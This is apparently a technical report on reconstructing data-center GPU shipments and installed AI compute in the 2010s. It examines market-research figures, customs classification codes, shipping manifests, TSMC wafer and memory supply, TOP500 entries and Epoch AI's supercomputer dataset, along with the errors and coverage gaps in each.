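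Some public copies of market-research figures contain errors. DatacenterDynamics gives TechInsights's 2023 total for Nvidia, AMD and Intel as 3.85 million units, which leaves 90,000 for AMD and Intel after subtracting Nvidia's units. Zuhair gives 500,000 for AMD and 400,000 for Intel, which together are exactly ten times as many, so each figure probably has an extra zero. An analyst who used Zuhair's figures would overestimate AMD and Intel's combined shipments by 810,000 units.

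### Cheap cards and top cards

Nvidia's best-known data-center GPUs, such as the V100 and A100, were probably a minority of the units it sold. The Next Platform argues that cheaper cards without HBM account for most shipments, even though the top cards with HBM provide most of the revenue and performance. It made what it called a "wild guess" that the top cards were around a quarter of Nvidia's units in 2022 and would rise to around a third by 2027.

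At the prices on Nvidia's 2019 slide, if V100s and T4s each brought in half of fiscal 2020 revenue, Nvidia sold about 708,000 GPUs, of which about 166,000, or 23 per cent, were V100s. Top cards would then have made up about a quarter of units without bringing in a dominant share of revenue.

With three cheap cards for each top card, the claim that top cards provide most of the peak compute is true only if a top card is more than three times as fast as the average cheap one. The cheap cards would have to average less than 42 TFLOPS if the top cards were V100s, which have an FP16 peak of 125 TFLOPS, and less than 104 TFLOPS if they were A100s, which peak at 312. The claim is therefore more likely to be true for 2022, when Nvidia was selling A100s, than for 2019.

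The split also matters for installed compute. Multiplying all 708,000 GPUs by the V100's FP16 speed gives 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the year's shipments. The V100s alone account for 2.1 × 10¹⁹. The true figure for this mix lies between the two and depends on the speed of the cheap cards. An analyst who knows only the total number of GPUs could therefore be wrong by a factor of up to about four.

The one-quarter share may not apply to earlier years either. The Next Platform made its guess for 2022, after Nvidia had added several inexpensive cards for inference. If top cards made up a larger part of sales in 2017, the average price was higher and the number of GPUs lower than a constant mix implies. Product-level data from IDC might settle this. Its 2024 release divides GPU shipments by brand and model, according to Shehabi and colleagues, but the public summary omits that breakdown.

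### Revisions and what they mean for 2017 to 2020

Market-research firms often revise their numbers, and readers can use the revisions to help judge how reliable the estimates are. Many of the largest revisions are to forecasts, however, and a wrong forecast is weak evidence that a firm miscounts past shipments.

In the best-known disagreement between IDC's releases, the 2024 data projected many more GPUs for the following years than the 2023 data had, because AI activity had increased. Shehabi and colleagues used the two projections as the upper and lower limits for shipments from 2024 to 2028. Omdia's projected growth rate fell between them. The disagreement does not affect IDC's estimates for 2017 to 2019.

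Smith and colleagues compared several editions and found that recent ones, by contrast, lowered the forecasts of GPU and custom-chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Part of the cut came from a change in the unit, because IDC now measures future high-end GPUs in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of the pieces of silicon in each product. A GPU with twice as much silicon as a B300 would count as two. IDC's revenue forecasts rose substantially during 2025 because it expected customers to buy fewer but more expensive units.

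Revenue forecasts have been no more stable. After the 2020 results, Omdia expected the market for data-center AI processors to reach $37 billion in 2026, but in August 2025 it put 2024 shipments of GPUs and AI accelerators at $123 billion. Wells Fargo once expected data-center GPU revenue of $33.8 billion in 2027. The Next Platform, drawing on Rakers's later model, expected more than $100 billion in 2028. These errors came mostly from the unforeseen boom in generative AI.

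Revisions to completed years matter more for a historical record, and they can come well after the year has ended. Berkeley Lab's 2024 study treated 2023 as a historical year, but by the 2026 study the reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 had been revised down. Smith and colleagues give this as a main reason their estimates of past electricity use also fell, but they do not state the size of the cut.

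The same percentage correction should not be applied to 2017 to 2020. In 2023 demand exceeded supply and revenue rose much faster than shipments, so a small error in the assumed price could change the unit estimate considerably. Prices were probably steadier in the late 2010s, but analysts still had to estimate the product mix and had no announced unit total to check their estimates against.

IDC's older figures may be inaccurate even if there is no known revision of them. IDC has little commercial reason to recheck its estimates for 2017, because its customers mostly want to know about current and future sales. It can therefore repeat an old estimate from one release to the next without testing it again, so agreement between its releases is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

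IDC also uses its estimate of worldwide custom-chip shipments as its US estimate, which is an error because Google also rents out TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. In 2024 custom chips made up 27 per cent of just over seven million accelerators, or about 1.9 million. If a fifth of them were outside the US, the US total was too high by about 380,000, or 5 per cent.

This substitution does not affect the public figure of 0.5 million for 2017 to 2019, which covers only GPUs. IDC's global count of custom chips would be more useful for a worldwide record than a US count. However, Omdia's forecasts for these chips are much higher than IDC's, and Smith and colleagues suggest that Omdia may include custom chips that do no AI work. Until the two firms' definitions are reconciled, adding Omdia's custom chips to IDC's GPUs could cause a larger error than leaving custom chips out.

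The GPU estimates could reasonably be off by a factor of two in either direction. Deloitte's price range alone spans that much, and so does the difference between a constant and a rising price in 2017. Actual US shipments could therefore have been as high as a million GPUs a year, compared with IDC's ceiling of 0.5 million.

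## Customs records and factory output

Figures from customs offices and chip factories can help check an estimate of total AI chip shipments, but they can't produce one, because no customs code or published production total isolates AI chips. Most AI chips did cross at least one border on the way to a data center, since the Taiwanese company TSMC made them and assemblers in several countries built them into cards and servers.

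### Product codes that mix AI chips with other goods

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), a list of six-digit codes that nearly all countries share. Each country can add its own digits, and US codes have ten in total. UN Comtrade, the United Nations database of trade statistics, generally provides data only at the six-digit level. AI hardware falls under at least four of the six-digit codes.

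| Code | What it covers | AI hardware | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | processing units | DGX servers, AI server racks | gaming desktops, motherboards |
| 8471.80 | other units of computers | HGX baseboards | assorted computer units |
| 8473.30 | computer parts and accessories | GPU cards | gaming cards, unfinished logic boards |
| 8542.31 | processors and controllers | bare GPU chips | CPUs, microcontrollers |

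The codes for servers, baseboards and cards are those used in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve. The economists chose these three codes as the closest match to AI hardware and warn that all three include other goods.

The extra digits in US tariff codes don't reliably separate AI hardware from other computer equipment. U.S. Customs and Border Protection assigned the same ten-digit code, 8471.50.0150, to a gaming desktop in *The tariff classification of a gaming desktop from China* (2018), a server maker's motherboard in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019), and a rack with 72 AI GPUs in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026).

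Graphics cards are just as hard to separate. A US customs ruling of June 2019, reproduced in FindHS.codes' *HS Code for Quadro video card is a graphics processing unit (GPU)*, covers both a Quadro display card and the V100 under the heading of graphics processing units. The ruling describes the V100 as a "video card", although customers bought it for computing.

In January 2026 Judge Wang (2026) ruled in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* that a 2021 Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining board belongs under customs code 8473.30.1180. The board carries a GA100, the chip design also used in the A100. The ten-digit code also covers modules for drawing images on a screen and unfinished logic boards. US customs had originally accepted that code, but the government argued for a different one in court, so even officials can disagree about how to classify such a board.

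In *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China*, the customs agency refused to put an AI accelerator without GPUs under the graphics-card code, 8473.30.1180. An analyst who used that code to count AI chips would therefore include gaming cards and miss at least this accelerator.

US customs codes were not useful for counting bare AI chips during the decade. Until July 2024, the US put every processor and controller under one code, 8542.31.0001, according to the US International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2024). It then split that code into 13, one of them for GPUs. Importers report the number of pieces under each code, but before the split that number also included microcontrollers, which sell in far larger numbers than data-center GPUs.

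The GPU customs code has not tracked GPU imports well, even since 2024. De Soyres and colleagues found that US imports recorded under the code were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. They think this is probably because assemblers put most GPUs into cards or servers before export, so the chips enter the US under other codes.

By a rough calculation, little of the trade in the 2010s was AI hardware. De Soyres and colleagues estimate that their three codes made up about 1 per cent of world merchandise trade in 2018, which totalled about $19 trillion, so the codes covered about $190 billion of goods. Nvidia's Data Center revenue in fiscal 2019 was $2.9 billion, or 1.5 per cent of that $190 billion. AI hardware's share of the recorded trade would be somewhat higher if it crossed two or three borders, but a modest change in sales of ordinary servers or computer parts could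 still hide a doubling of AI chip shipments.

The US government also could not rely on the codes alone when it wanted to tax only certain advanced chips in January 2026. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the order covers the same three codes but applies only to products with a chip that meets set technical parameters, including total processing performance. Trade statistics for the 2010s contain no performance data, so analysts cannot filter them in a similar way.

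### How the same chip enters the statistics twice

Trade statistics record each border crossing, and an AI chip could cross several borders before anyone used it. The 2026 ruling on the 72-GPU rack describes a typical route. Trays that already hold the GPUs go from Taiwan to Mexico under 8471.50. Workers in Mexico mount them in a rack with cooling, power and network equipment, and the finished rack enters the US, also under 8471.50. Adding Mexican and US imports together would count all 72 GPUs twice.

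At 2019 prices, eight V100s might enter Mexico as cards worth $72,000 and leave for the US in a server worth $120,000. World imports under the three codes would rise by $192,000, although the only finished product is the $120,000 server. Subtracting exports from imports would not isolate the value of the GPUs either. Mexico's net imports would be minus $48,000, because the server also contains a CPU, memory and other parts.

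The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* reports that the economist Waugh believes some AI supply chains cross the US–Mexico border several times.

Trade through Hong Kong causes more double counting. Miller (2025) explains in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* that UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip sent from one to the other counts as an export. This matters for Nvidia because its main sales subsidiary, Nvidia Singapore, had its principal office in Hong Kong.

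Customs statistics miss chips that arrive inside finished products, because customs offices record the product and not its parts. Miller estimates that the US used about $156 billion of chips in 2024, made $68 billion and imported $40 billion as chips. The remaining $50 billion or so must have arrived inside phones, computers and other goods. Figures for trade in chips alone therefore omit much of what a country uses. Server trade figures also include many machines with no AI chip.

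Two countries can also record the same shipment under different codes. In July 2025 the US and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes together, according to de Soyres and colleagues. The US put most of it under 8471.50, whereas Taiwan reported more under each of the other two. An analyst should therefore add up the trade under all three codes before comparing countries. This makes the figures more consistent but includes more ordinary goods.

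In 2018 the US began charging extra duties on Chinese goods under tariff code 8473.30.1180, which gave companies a reason to move assembly elsewhere. A later fall in imports from China would not necessarily mean that fewer graphics cards reached the US.

### Shipping records sold by commercial services

Companies such as Panjiva and ImportGenius sell records of individual shipments, compiled largely from ships' manifests. Unlike trade statistics, these records can name the sender and the recipient, so researchers can search for Nvidia. However, the descriptions of the goods are often too vague to identify a product.

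Advanced Cluster Systems' *First Amended Complaint* (2021), filed in a patent lawsuit, summarizes import records for five shipments from Nvidia Singapore to its American parent, three in 2016 and two in 2017. The records describe the contents as "Computer Graphics Cards" and give a combined weight of 14,064 kilograms. The summary does not include the models or number of cards, so the shipments could have held P100s, gaming cards or both.

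The weight gives a rough upper limit on the number of cards. If each card weighed at least half a kilogram with its packaging, the five shipments held at most about 28,000 cards. At $9,000 each, the late-decade price of a V100, they would have been worth about $253 million. Advanced Cluster Systems puts Nvidia Singapore's revenue at $13.8 billion over fiscal 2017 and 2018, so the shipments made up less than 2 per cent of the subsidiary's sales. If they held gaming cards at $699 each, the share was about 0.1 per cent.

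If Nvidia's average prices in 2016 and 2017 had been the same as in 2022, it would have sold 600,000 to 708,000 data-center GPUs worldwide in those two years, and 28,000 cards would be 4 to 5 per cent of that total. The limit applies only to these five shipments, so it can't rule out any of the estimates of Nvidia's total sales.

Advanced Cluster Systems used the records to argue that a Delaware court had jurisdiction over Nvidia Singapore. A few shipments to the US were enough for that, so it didn't need a complete list. The table also leaves out cards that went straight to server makers. US records would list those cards under other recipients' names, or not at all if the server makers were outside the US.

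Air freight is probably a larger gap, since companies often fly goods worth thousands of dollars per kilogram. Panjiva and ImportGenius sued US customs for refusing to give them aircraft manifests, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim, as Justia's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020) reports. The case depended on two laws that Congress passed in 1996. The first added aircraft to the disclosure rule, and the second replaced part of the wording a few months later. According to Midpage's *Panjiva Inc v United States*, the court held that the rule covers only ships.

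Companies can also ask US customs to keep their details in ship manifests confidential. Each approval lasts two years under the federal regulations published by eCFR. A company could disappear from the records and return when its approval lapsed, which would look like a change in shipments, so growth in the number of recorded shipments is weak evidence of growth in sales.

### What TSMC's wafer totals leave out

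TSMC manufactured Nvidia's main data-center GPUs throughout the decade. It published its revenue every month. Every quarter, it also reported its shipments of wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once, and broke down its revenue by manufacturing process, region and product type. It did not break down wafer shipments by customer or chip, and its annual reports identified its largest customers only by letter.

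TSMC's revenue breakdown by process is too coarse to isolate AI chips. The 16-nanometre process that made the P100 also made the GTX 1080 gaming card's chip and Apple's A10 phone processor. The breakdown by product is little better, because the "high performance computing" category that TSMC reported from 2019 included processors for personal computers and gaming cards as well as data-center chips.

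Data-center GPUs also needed very few wafers. Nvidia's 2017 white paper lists the V100's chip at 815 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60. If Nvidia had sold no other data-center product in fiscal 2020, it would have sold 331,000 V100s. TSMC would have needed only about 11,000 wafers to make them, even if half the chips on each wafer were defective. That is about 0.1 per cent of the roughly 10 million wafers, measured in 300-millimetre equivalents, that TSMC shipped that year. Nvidia could have doubled its orders without a visible change in the total.

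### Packaging and memory from 2016

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are more promising because far fewer products used them. In the P100 and V100, TSMC mounted the GPU and its memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon, a technique it calls CoWoS. Each package held one GPU, so the number of CoWoS packages would be an upper limit on the number of GPUs. The true number would be lower because other companies' chips used the same technique.

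Memory could provide a separate limit. A V100 carried four stacks of HBM, so the largest number of V100s that a given supply could support is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{S}{4}$$

where *S* is the number of stacks that memory makers delivered. The 331,000 V100s in the fiscal 2020 example would have needed 1.32 million stacks. With revenue split equally between the V100 and the T4, the 166,000 V100s would have needed only 664,000. A reliable figure of, say, one million stacks for that period would rule out the higher estimate, as long as Nvidia had no large stock left from earlier years.

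No public figure of this kind is available for 2016 to 2020. TSMC did not report its CoWoS output separately, and the main HBM makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, did not publish how many stacks they sold. Research firms collect some of this information for their paid models, but their published estimates do not include stack counts for these years.

Even a complete count of HBM stacks would include some that did not go to Nvidia, because Google's TPUs from the v2 onward and some AMD gaming cards also used HBM. The count would also miss the T4 and Nvidia's other cheap inference cards. It could therefore set an upper limit on the number of top cards, and on much of the installed compute, but not on total shipments.

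There is no comparable limit for chips before the P100, because Nvidia's earlier data-center cards used conventional packaging and the same GDDR5 memory as gaming cards. Xilinx already used CoWoS for its reconfigurable chips, so CoWoS output from those years gives no information about GPUs. Many of the early cards also shared their chip design with gaming cards. The K20X, for example, used the same GK110 design as the first GeForce GTX Titan, so even an exact count of GK110 chips from TSMC would not show how many went into data centers.

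## Lists of installed supercomputers and AI clusters

Lists of supercomputers show where some of these chips ended up. They often give a machine's accelerator type and enough detail to work out the number installed, so an analyst can count GPUs without guessing a price. The TOP500 covers the whole decade, while Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers is systematic only from 2019. Each covers only a small share of the AI chips in use.

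### From a TOP500 entry to a GPU count

According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2017), the list started in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany. A small group of researchers in the US and Germany has since published a list every June and November. Owners voluntarily submit a result on Linpack, a benchmark that measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations at FP64.

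The November 2015 spreadsheet from TOP500 (2015) has columns for each machine's country, year, measured speed, peak speed, total cores, accelerator model and accelerator cores. It has no column for the number of accelerators, which an analyst has to calculate as

$$N=\frac{A}{c}$$

where *A* is the machine's accelerator cores and *c* is the number of cores in one accelerator. For Nvidia GPUs, a "core" on the list is a streaming multiprocessor, a block that contains many of the small arithmetic units Nvidia itself calls cores.

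TOP500's *Highlights* (2012) lists 261,632 accelerator cores for Titan. Dividing by the 14 multiprocessors in each of its K20X GPUs gives 18,688 GPUs. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2012* confirms this count, describing 18,688 nodes (individual servers within the machine) with one GPU each. Dividing instead by the 2,688 small cores that Nvidia advertises for a K20X would give only 97 GPUs.

Some versions of the list give only a machine's total cores, including those in its CPUs. The calculation then depends on the layout of a node. Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, has 2,414,592 cores in TOP500's *November 2019* (2019). According to TOP500 (2018), each node has two 22-core CPUs and six V100s with 80 multiprocessors each, so

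$$N=\frac{2{,}414{,}592}{2\times 22+6\times 80}\times 6=4{,}608\times 6=27{,}648$$

This matches the number of V100s in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but the 2018 TOP500 summary lists Summit with 4,356 nodes, which would mean 26,136 GPUs, or 5.5 per cent fewer. The lower number probably comes from an earlier Linpack run on part of the machine.

The same method works for other machines, including two from the June 2020 TOP500 list. The Marconi-100 row is based on an assumed four V100s per node, as in Sierra, a similar IBM machine.

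| Machine | List | Cores in the entry | Divisor | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | November 2012 | 261,632 (accelerators only) | 14 per K20X | 18,688 |
| Piz Daint | November 2014 | 73,808 (accelerators only) | 14 per K20X | 5,272 |
| Tianhe-2 | November 2015 | 2,736,000 (accelerators only) | 57 per Xeon Phi | 48,000 |
| Summit | November 2019 | 2,414,592 (all) | 524 per node with six V100s | 27,648 |
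| Piz Daint, upgraded | June 2020 | 387,872 (all) | 68 per node with one P100 | 5,704 |
| Marconi-100 | June 2020 | 347,776 (all) | 352 per node with four V100s | 3,952 |

Every division gives a whole number, which suggests that the assumed layouts are right. The results are counts of the GPUs in a machine at one time, so they leave out replacements for failed GPUs.

Adding up accelerator cores across the list is less reliable, because a core means something different for each chip. The average number of accelerator cores per accelerated system rose from about 80,000 in November 2016 to 294,000 a year later, largely because of chips from the Japanese company PEZY. One PEZY machine, Gyoukou, had nearly 20 million cores, about two-thirds of all the accelerator cores on the list.

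The total number of accelerator cores is more useful for 2011, when Nvidia GPUs were in 35 of the 39 accelerated systems. The Register's *Accelerators tag team in Top500 supercomputer CPU smackdown* (2012) reports 336,168 accelerator cores on the November 2011 list. At 14 or more cores per GPU, the list included at most about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs. If Tesla shipments grew at a steady rate between Nvidia's two announcements, Nvidia shipped about 92,000 Tesla GPUs in fiscal 2009 to 2012, and the TOP500 machines would have held at most about a quarter of them.

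Exact counts can also reveal errors in revenue-based estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites reporting by The Next Platform that implies Oak Ridge got a discount of almost 50 per cent on Summit's GPUs. Summit and Sierra together had 44,928 V100s. If Nvidia sold all of them at half the usual $9,000, an analyst who divided the revenue by the full price would count only half of them.

### Accelerated systems from 2010 to 2019

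The number of accelerated systems on the list rose from fewer than 30 in November 2010 to 145 in November 2019. The table's counts up to 2017 come from TOP500's summary of each November list, and the totals for 2018 and 2019 come from the 2018 summary and TOP500 (2019). The Nvidia figures for 2018 and 2019 come from The Next Platform and CRN's *Top 500 Supercomputers* (2019) because the TOP500 summaries for those years don't have usable Nvidia counts. The 2019 summary, for example, shows zero for Nvidia's Hopper and Ampere chips, which did not yet exist.

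TOP500's summaries do not give the accelerated systems' share of total performance. An Nvidia announcement reproduced in *Accelerator use surges in world's top supercomputers* (Alsop, 2015) puts their performance at 143 petaflops in November 2015, or 34 per cent of the total. For the other years, the last column gives an approximate minimum, calculated by adding the measured speeds of the accelerated machines in the top ten and treating every other accelerated system as only as fast as the last machine on the list.

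| November list | Accelerated systems | With Nvidia GPUs | Total performance (petaflops) | Accelerated share of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 or 28 | 10 | 44.2 | at least 12% |
| 2011 | 39 | 35 | 74.2 | at least 9% |
| 2012 | 62 | 50 | 162 | at least 17% |
| 2013 | 53 | 38 | 250 | at least 27% |
| 2014 | 75 | 50 | 309 | at least 25% |
| 2015 | 104 | 66 | 420 | 34% (minimum by the same method: 20%) |
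| 2016 | 86 | 60 | 672 | at least 13% |
| 2017 | 102 | 86 | 845 | at least 17% |
| 2018 | 138 | 135 | 1,410 | at least 34% |
| 2019 | 145 | 136 | – | – |

The true shares were probably well above these minimums, as in 2015. Applying the same method to the systems without accelerators shows that accelerated systems supplied at most 67 per cent of the list's performance in 2018. Their share that year was therefore between a third and two-thirds. These shares include the performance of the accelerated systems' CPUs.

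The count for 2010 is uncertain because TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) gives both 17 and 28. According to The Register's *Top 500 supers* (2010), the 28 were 16 systems with IBM's Cell processor, 10 with Nvidia GPUs and 2 with AMD GPUs. The lower total includes only 6 Cell systems and 1 with AMD GPUs, but the same 10 Nvidia systems, so the uncertainty hardly affects a count of Nvidia's chips.

The definition of an accelerator matters more in 2016. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) counts 86 accelerated systems, excluding another 10 that used the Xeon Phi as their main processor. It also classes China's Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, as having no accelerators. The Next Platform points out that TaihuLight's chip could count as a processor and accelerator combined. Including TaihuLight would add 14 percentage points to the accelerated share for 2016.

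*Accelerator Demand Should Grow Ten-Fold According to Top 500 Supercomputers* (2018), by the investment firm ARK Invest, estimates that GPUs provided 20 per cent of newly added performance in 2010 and 76 per cent in 2018. TOP500's summaries do not include this measure, so the figures need checking against the full lists. The 2018 figure is plausible, because Summit, Sierra and Japan's ABCI, all new machines with V100 GPUs, had a combined 258 petaflops, equal to 46 per cent of the list's net growth in the year to November 2018.

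The number of accelerated systems is a poor guide to chip sales. Between November 2015 and November 2016, the number with Nvidia GPUs fell from 66 to 60, while Nvidia's Data Center revenue more than doubled over roughly the same period. From 2013 to 2019, the number of systems grew 3.6-fold, while the revenue grew about 16-fold.

### What the TOP500 misses

Most of the missing GPUs were probably in the data centers of hyperscalers and other companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* explains that cloud companies have little reason to take part, because a Linpack run uses machines and engineers that could be doing paid work. Companies may also want to hide the size of their clusters from competitors. Google's TPUs would be absent in any case, since Google did not design them for FP64 arithmetic. Some large scientific machines are missing too. TOP500 noted that the University of Illinois chose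 not to submit a result for its Blue Waters supercomputer in 2012.

The TOP500's Chinese entries are an unreliable guide to how much hardware China had installed. The list had 61 Chinese systems in November 2014 and 37 in June 2015. By November 2015 it had 109, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2015). This jump probably owes more to a change in what companies chose to submit than to new construction. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that US sanctions on Chinese supercomputer companies later made China more secretive. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems altogether in 2022, but some gaps in the list may date from the end of the 2010s.

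Many TOP500 entries were commercial clusters of ordinary servers. TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) reports that 287 of the 500 systems belonged to commercial and industrial customers, and that IBM and HP had sold all but five of these. HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019) reports that three Chinese companies, Lenovo, Sugon and Inspur, had supplied 310 of the 500 systems on the November 2019 list. ServeTheHome found that of the 153 new systems in November 2018, 110 used Ethernet, the ordinary network technology common among industrial customers, and 100 had no accelerators.

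These numbers are consistent with the suspicion that manufacturers entered batches of near-identical clusters that did no scientific work, but they do not prove it. Such entries add few GPUs to the list and push smaller GPU machines off it, which lowers the share of listed systems that use accelerators.

A machine can also drop off the list while it is still running. The last system on the November 2018 list had ranked 341st six months earlier, so about 159 systems had dropped off. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) reports the lowest turnover in two decades, but the same calculation still gives 78 systems. Nvidia's AI cluster, the DGX SaturnV Volta, fell from 149th place in November 2017 to 469th in June 2019.

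This makes the list a poor source for the installed base, and a fall in the number of accelerated systems on it does not show that owners scrapped them. TOP500's *Highlights* (2013), for example, counts 53 such systems, down from 62 a year earlier. The list can also include machines that have been shut down. According to TOP500 (2019), the Japanese research institute RIKEN shut down Shoubu system B in March 2019 without telling the list's compilers, who then removed it.

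The minimum size for an entry excluded most small GPU clusters. At Titan's measured speed per GPU, a machine needed about 80 K20Xs to make the list in November 2012, and at Summit's, it needed about 160 V100s in November 2018. Clusters needed many more cards to qualify if the cards had weak FP64 performance. In November 2015, about 71 K80 boards had enough peak FP64 speed, but it would have taken nearly 1,000 M40s, even though the M40 is more than three-quarters as fast as the K80 at FP32.

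Linpack results also understate the growth in AI compute. Summit was 8.4 times as fast as Titan on Linpack, but its V100 GPUs had a combined FP16 peak of about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with tensor cores. That is 47 times the combined FP32 peak of Titan's GPUs, used here because they have no FP16 figure.

Linpack results for early GPU machines could be far below their peak speed. HPCwire's *TOP500 Sluggish, But Chinese Supers May Portend Big Changes Ahead* (2010) reports that China's Mole-8.5 reached 207 of a possible 1,138 teraflops, or 18 per cent. Summit reached 74 per cent in 2019. An analyst who estimated GPU numbers from Linpack results alone would therefore undercount Mole-8.5's GPUs much more than Summit's.

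### Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers

Epoch AI's dataset, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* introduced in 2025, includes some of the company clusters missing from the TOP500. It has 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 from before 2019. The researchers ran automated web searches for each 12-day period from 2019 on, used a language model to extract the names of possible clusters, and checked the details by hand. For 2016 to 2018 they used about 80 per cent fewer search terms, because they mainly wanted to know which systems were in the top ten at the start of 2019.

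The dataset also draws on TOP500 lists from June 2014 onward and uses the same division of accelerator cores to count chips. Because the two sources are not independent, their agreement on a machine such as Titan is weak evidence that the count is right.

To qualify, a system must contain chips suited to AI and stand on a single campus. When it started operating, it must also have had at least 1 per cent of the peak performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The comparison uses each system's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Summit led at the start of 2019, so the minimum was then equivalent to about 276 V100s.

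Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a fixed minimum of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for including systems from before 2017 in the dataset. A cluster would have needed about 2,500 K20X GPUs to reach this at FP32. Even Tianhe-1A, the fastest supercomputer of November 2010, would have fallen short on its GPUs alone. At the speed of the later M2090, its 7,168 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2010) would have had a peak of 9.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at FP32. The dataset therefore cannot show how AI clusters developed in the first half of the decade.

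Epoch AI gives each entry a certainty rating for how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described. The standard analysis includes only systems rated "Confirmed" or "Likely". It also excludes planned systems, probable duplicates and clusters that may not be on a single site. These exclusions leave 470 systems, only 81 of which began operating before 2019.

Entries rated "Confirmed" can still contain inexact details. The starting date is usually the first date on which the researchers could confirm that a system was running, which may be a few months late. Some systems from late 2019 may therefore appear under 2020. Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese systems in the public data and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, which can change a value by up to a third.

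The dataset also includes many clusters that owners built for work other than AI, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Summit and Sierra, the largest systems of 2019, were mainly scientific machines. Epoch AI later renamed the dataset and has since stopped maintaining it in favor of one on large data centers, so this dataset's record of the 2010s is unlikely to improve.

### How much of the world's AI compute the dataset covers

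*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of early 2025. It includes 20 to 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs. This uneven coverage also affects Epoch AI's reconstructions of the installed stock, which use the dataset to divide Nvidia's revenue among chip types.

The estimate for 2025 may not apply to earlier years. The dataset contains about 26,000 K20Xs, 92 per cent of them in Titan and Piz Daint, and about 10,000 K40s. That total of 36,000 GPUs is 8 per cent of the 450,000 Teslas that Nvidia had shipped by March 2015.

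Coverage of the V100 looks better, with about 203,000 in the dataset. Nvidia's Data Center revenue totalled about $7.8 billion over fiscal 2018 to 2020. If V100s at $9,000 each brought in between half and all of that, Nvidia sold 436,000 to 872,000 of them, and the dataset covers 23 to 47 per cent. The true share could be lower, since Nvidia kept selling V100s after January 2020 and gave some buyers large discounts. Higher coverage around 2019 would still make sense, because governments owned many of the largest clusters and published their specifications.

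The only published estimate of the dataset's coverage between 2010 and 2020 is for China in 2020. At the end of that year, the Chinese systems in the dataset had a combined FP16 peak of about 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. IDC put the country's total at 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which implies coverage of 14 per cent.

IDC's total for China seems high compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for all Nvidia data-center chips worldwide in the spring of 2020. If that worldwide stock grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s by December, and IDC's total for China would have equalled half of it. IDC may have counted hardware that the dataset's definition excludes. If so, the dataset's coverage of Chinese AI supercomputers was higher than 14 per cent.

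### What the dataset shows for 2019 and 2020

In January 2019, Summit had the highest performance and the most chips of the ten leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and that it needed 13 megawatts. A footnote gives Summit's FP16 performance as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. The correct value, 3.5 × 10¹⁸, follows from the number of V100s and fits the paper's statement that xAI's Colossus was more than 50 times as fast in 2025.

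Systems with more than 10,000 chips were still rare in 2019. V100s supplied over 90 per cent of the performance in the dataset from 2019 to 2021. That share is weak evidence about the world's total stock, because the dataset includes few TPUs and because companies often ran the smaller cards they bought for inference in ordinary servers.

The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, about equally because they used more chips and because the chips were faster. Extending this trend back into the 2010s would be a mistake, because the researchers found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above it. They could not tell whether these really were the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset missed others. They expect that including earlier systems would lower the growth rate for the number of chips.

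Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019, and governments and universities owned about 60 per cent. By 2025 the companies' share had risen to about 80 per cent. Their share probably did rise, but the 2019 figure almost certainly understates it, because governments publish much more about their machines than companies do.

A moderate difference in coverage between public and company systems could reverse the 2019 result. If the dataset included half of all public AI compute but only a tenth of what companies owned, companies would have owned about 77 per cent of the true total. The dataset's overall coverage would then be 19 per cent, which is within the range estimated for 2025. Hyperscalers alone accounted for almost half of Nvidia's data-center sales by early 2020, which also suggests that companies owned a larger share than the dataset shows.

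The split between countries is even less certain. At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70 per cent of the performance in the dataset and China had about 20 per cent. China's share rose to about 40 per cent by the start of 2022, but the researchers do not know whether this was a real change or a result of low coverage. The dataset has so few systems that one large cluster can noticeably shift a country's share.

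## Energy studies that estimate servers in operation

Researchers who study the electricity use of data centers have to estimate how many servers are running, because a server uses power only while it is switched on. They also publish their methods in detail, so their studies contain the best public estimates of the installed base. Lists of supercomputers leave out most servers, and shipment figures don't show how many machines are still running. The energy studies cover servers of every kind but have no separate figures for AI servers before 2017.

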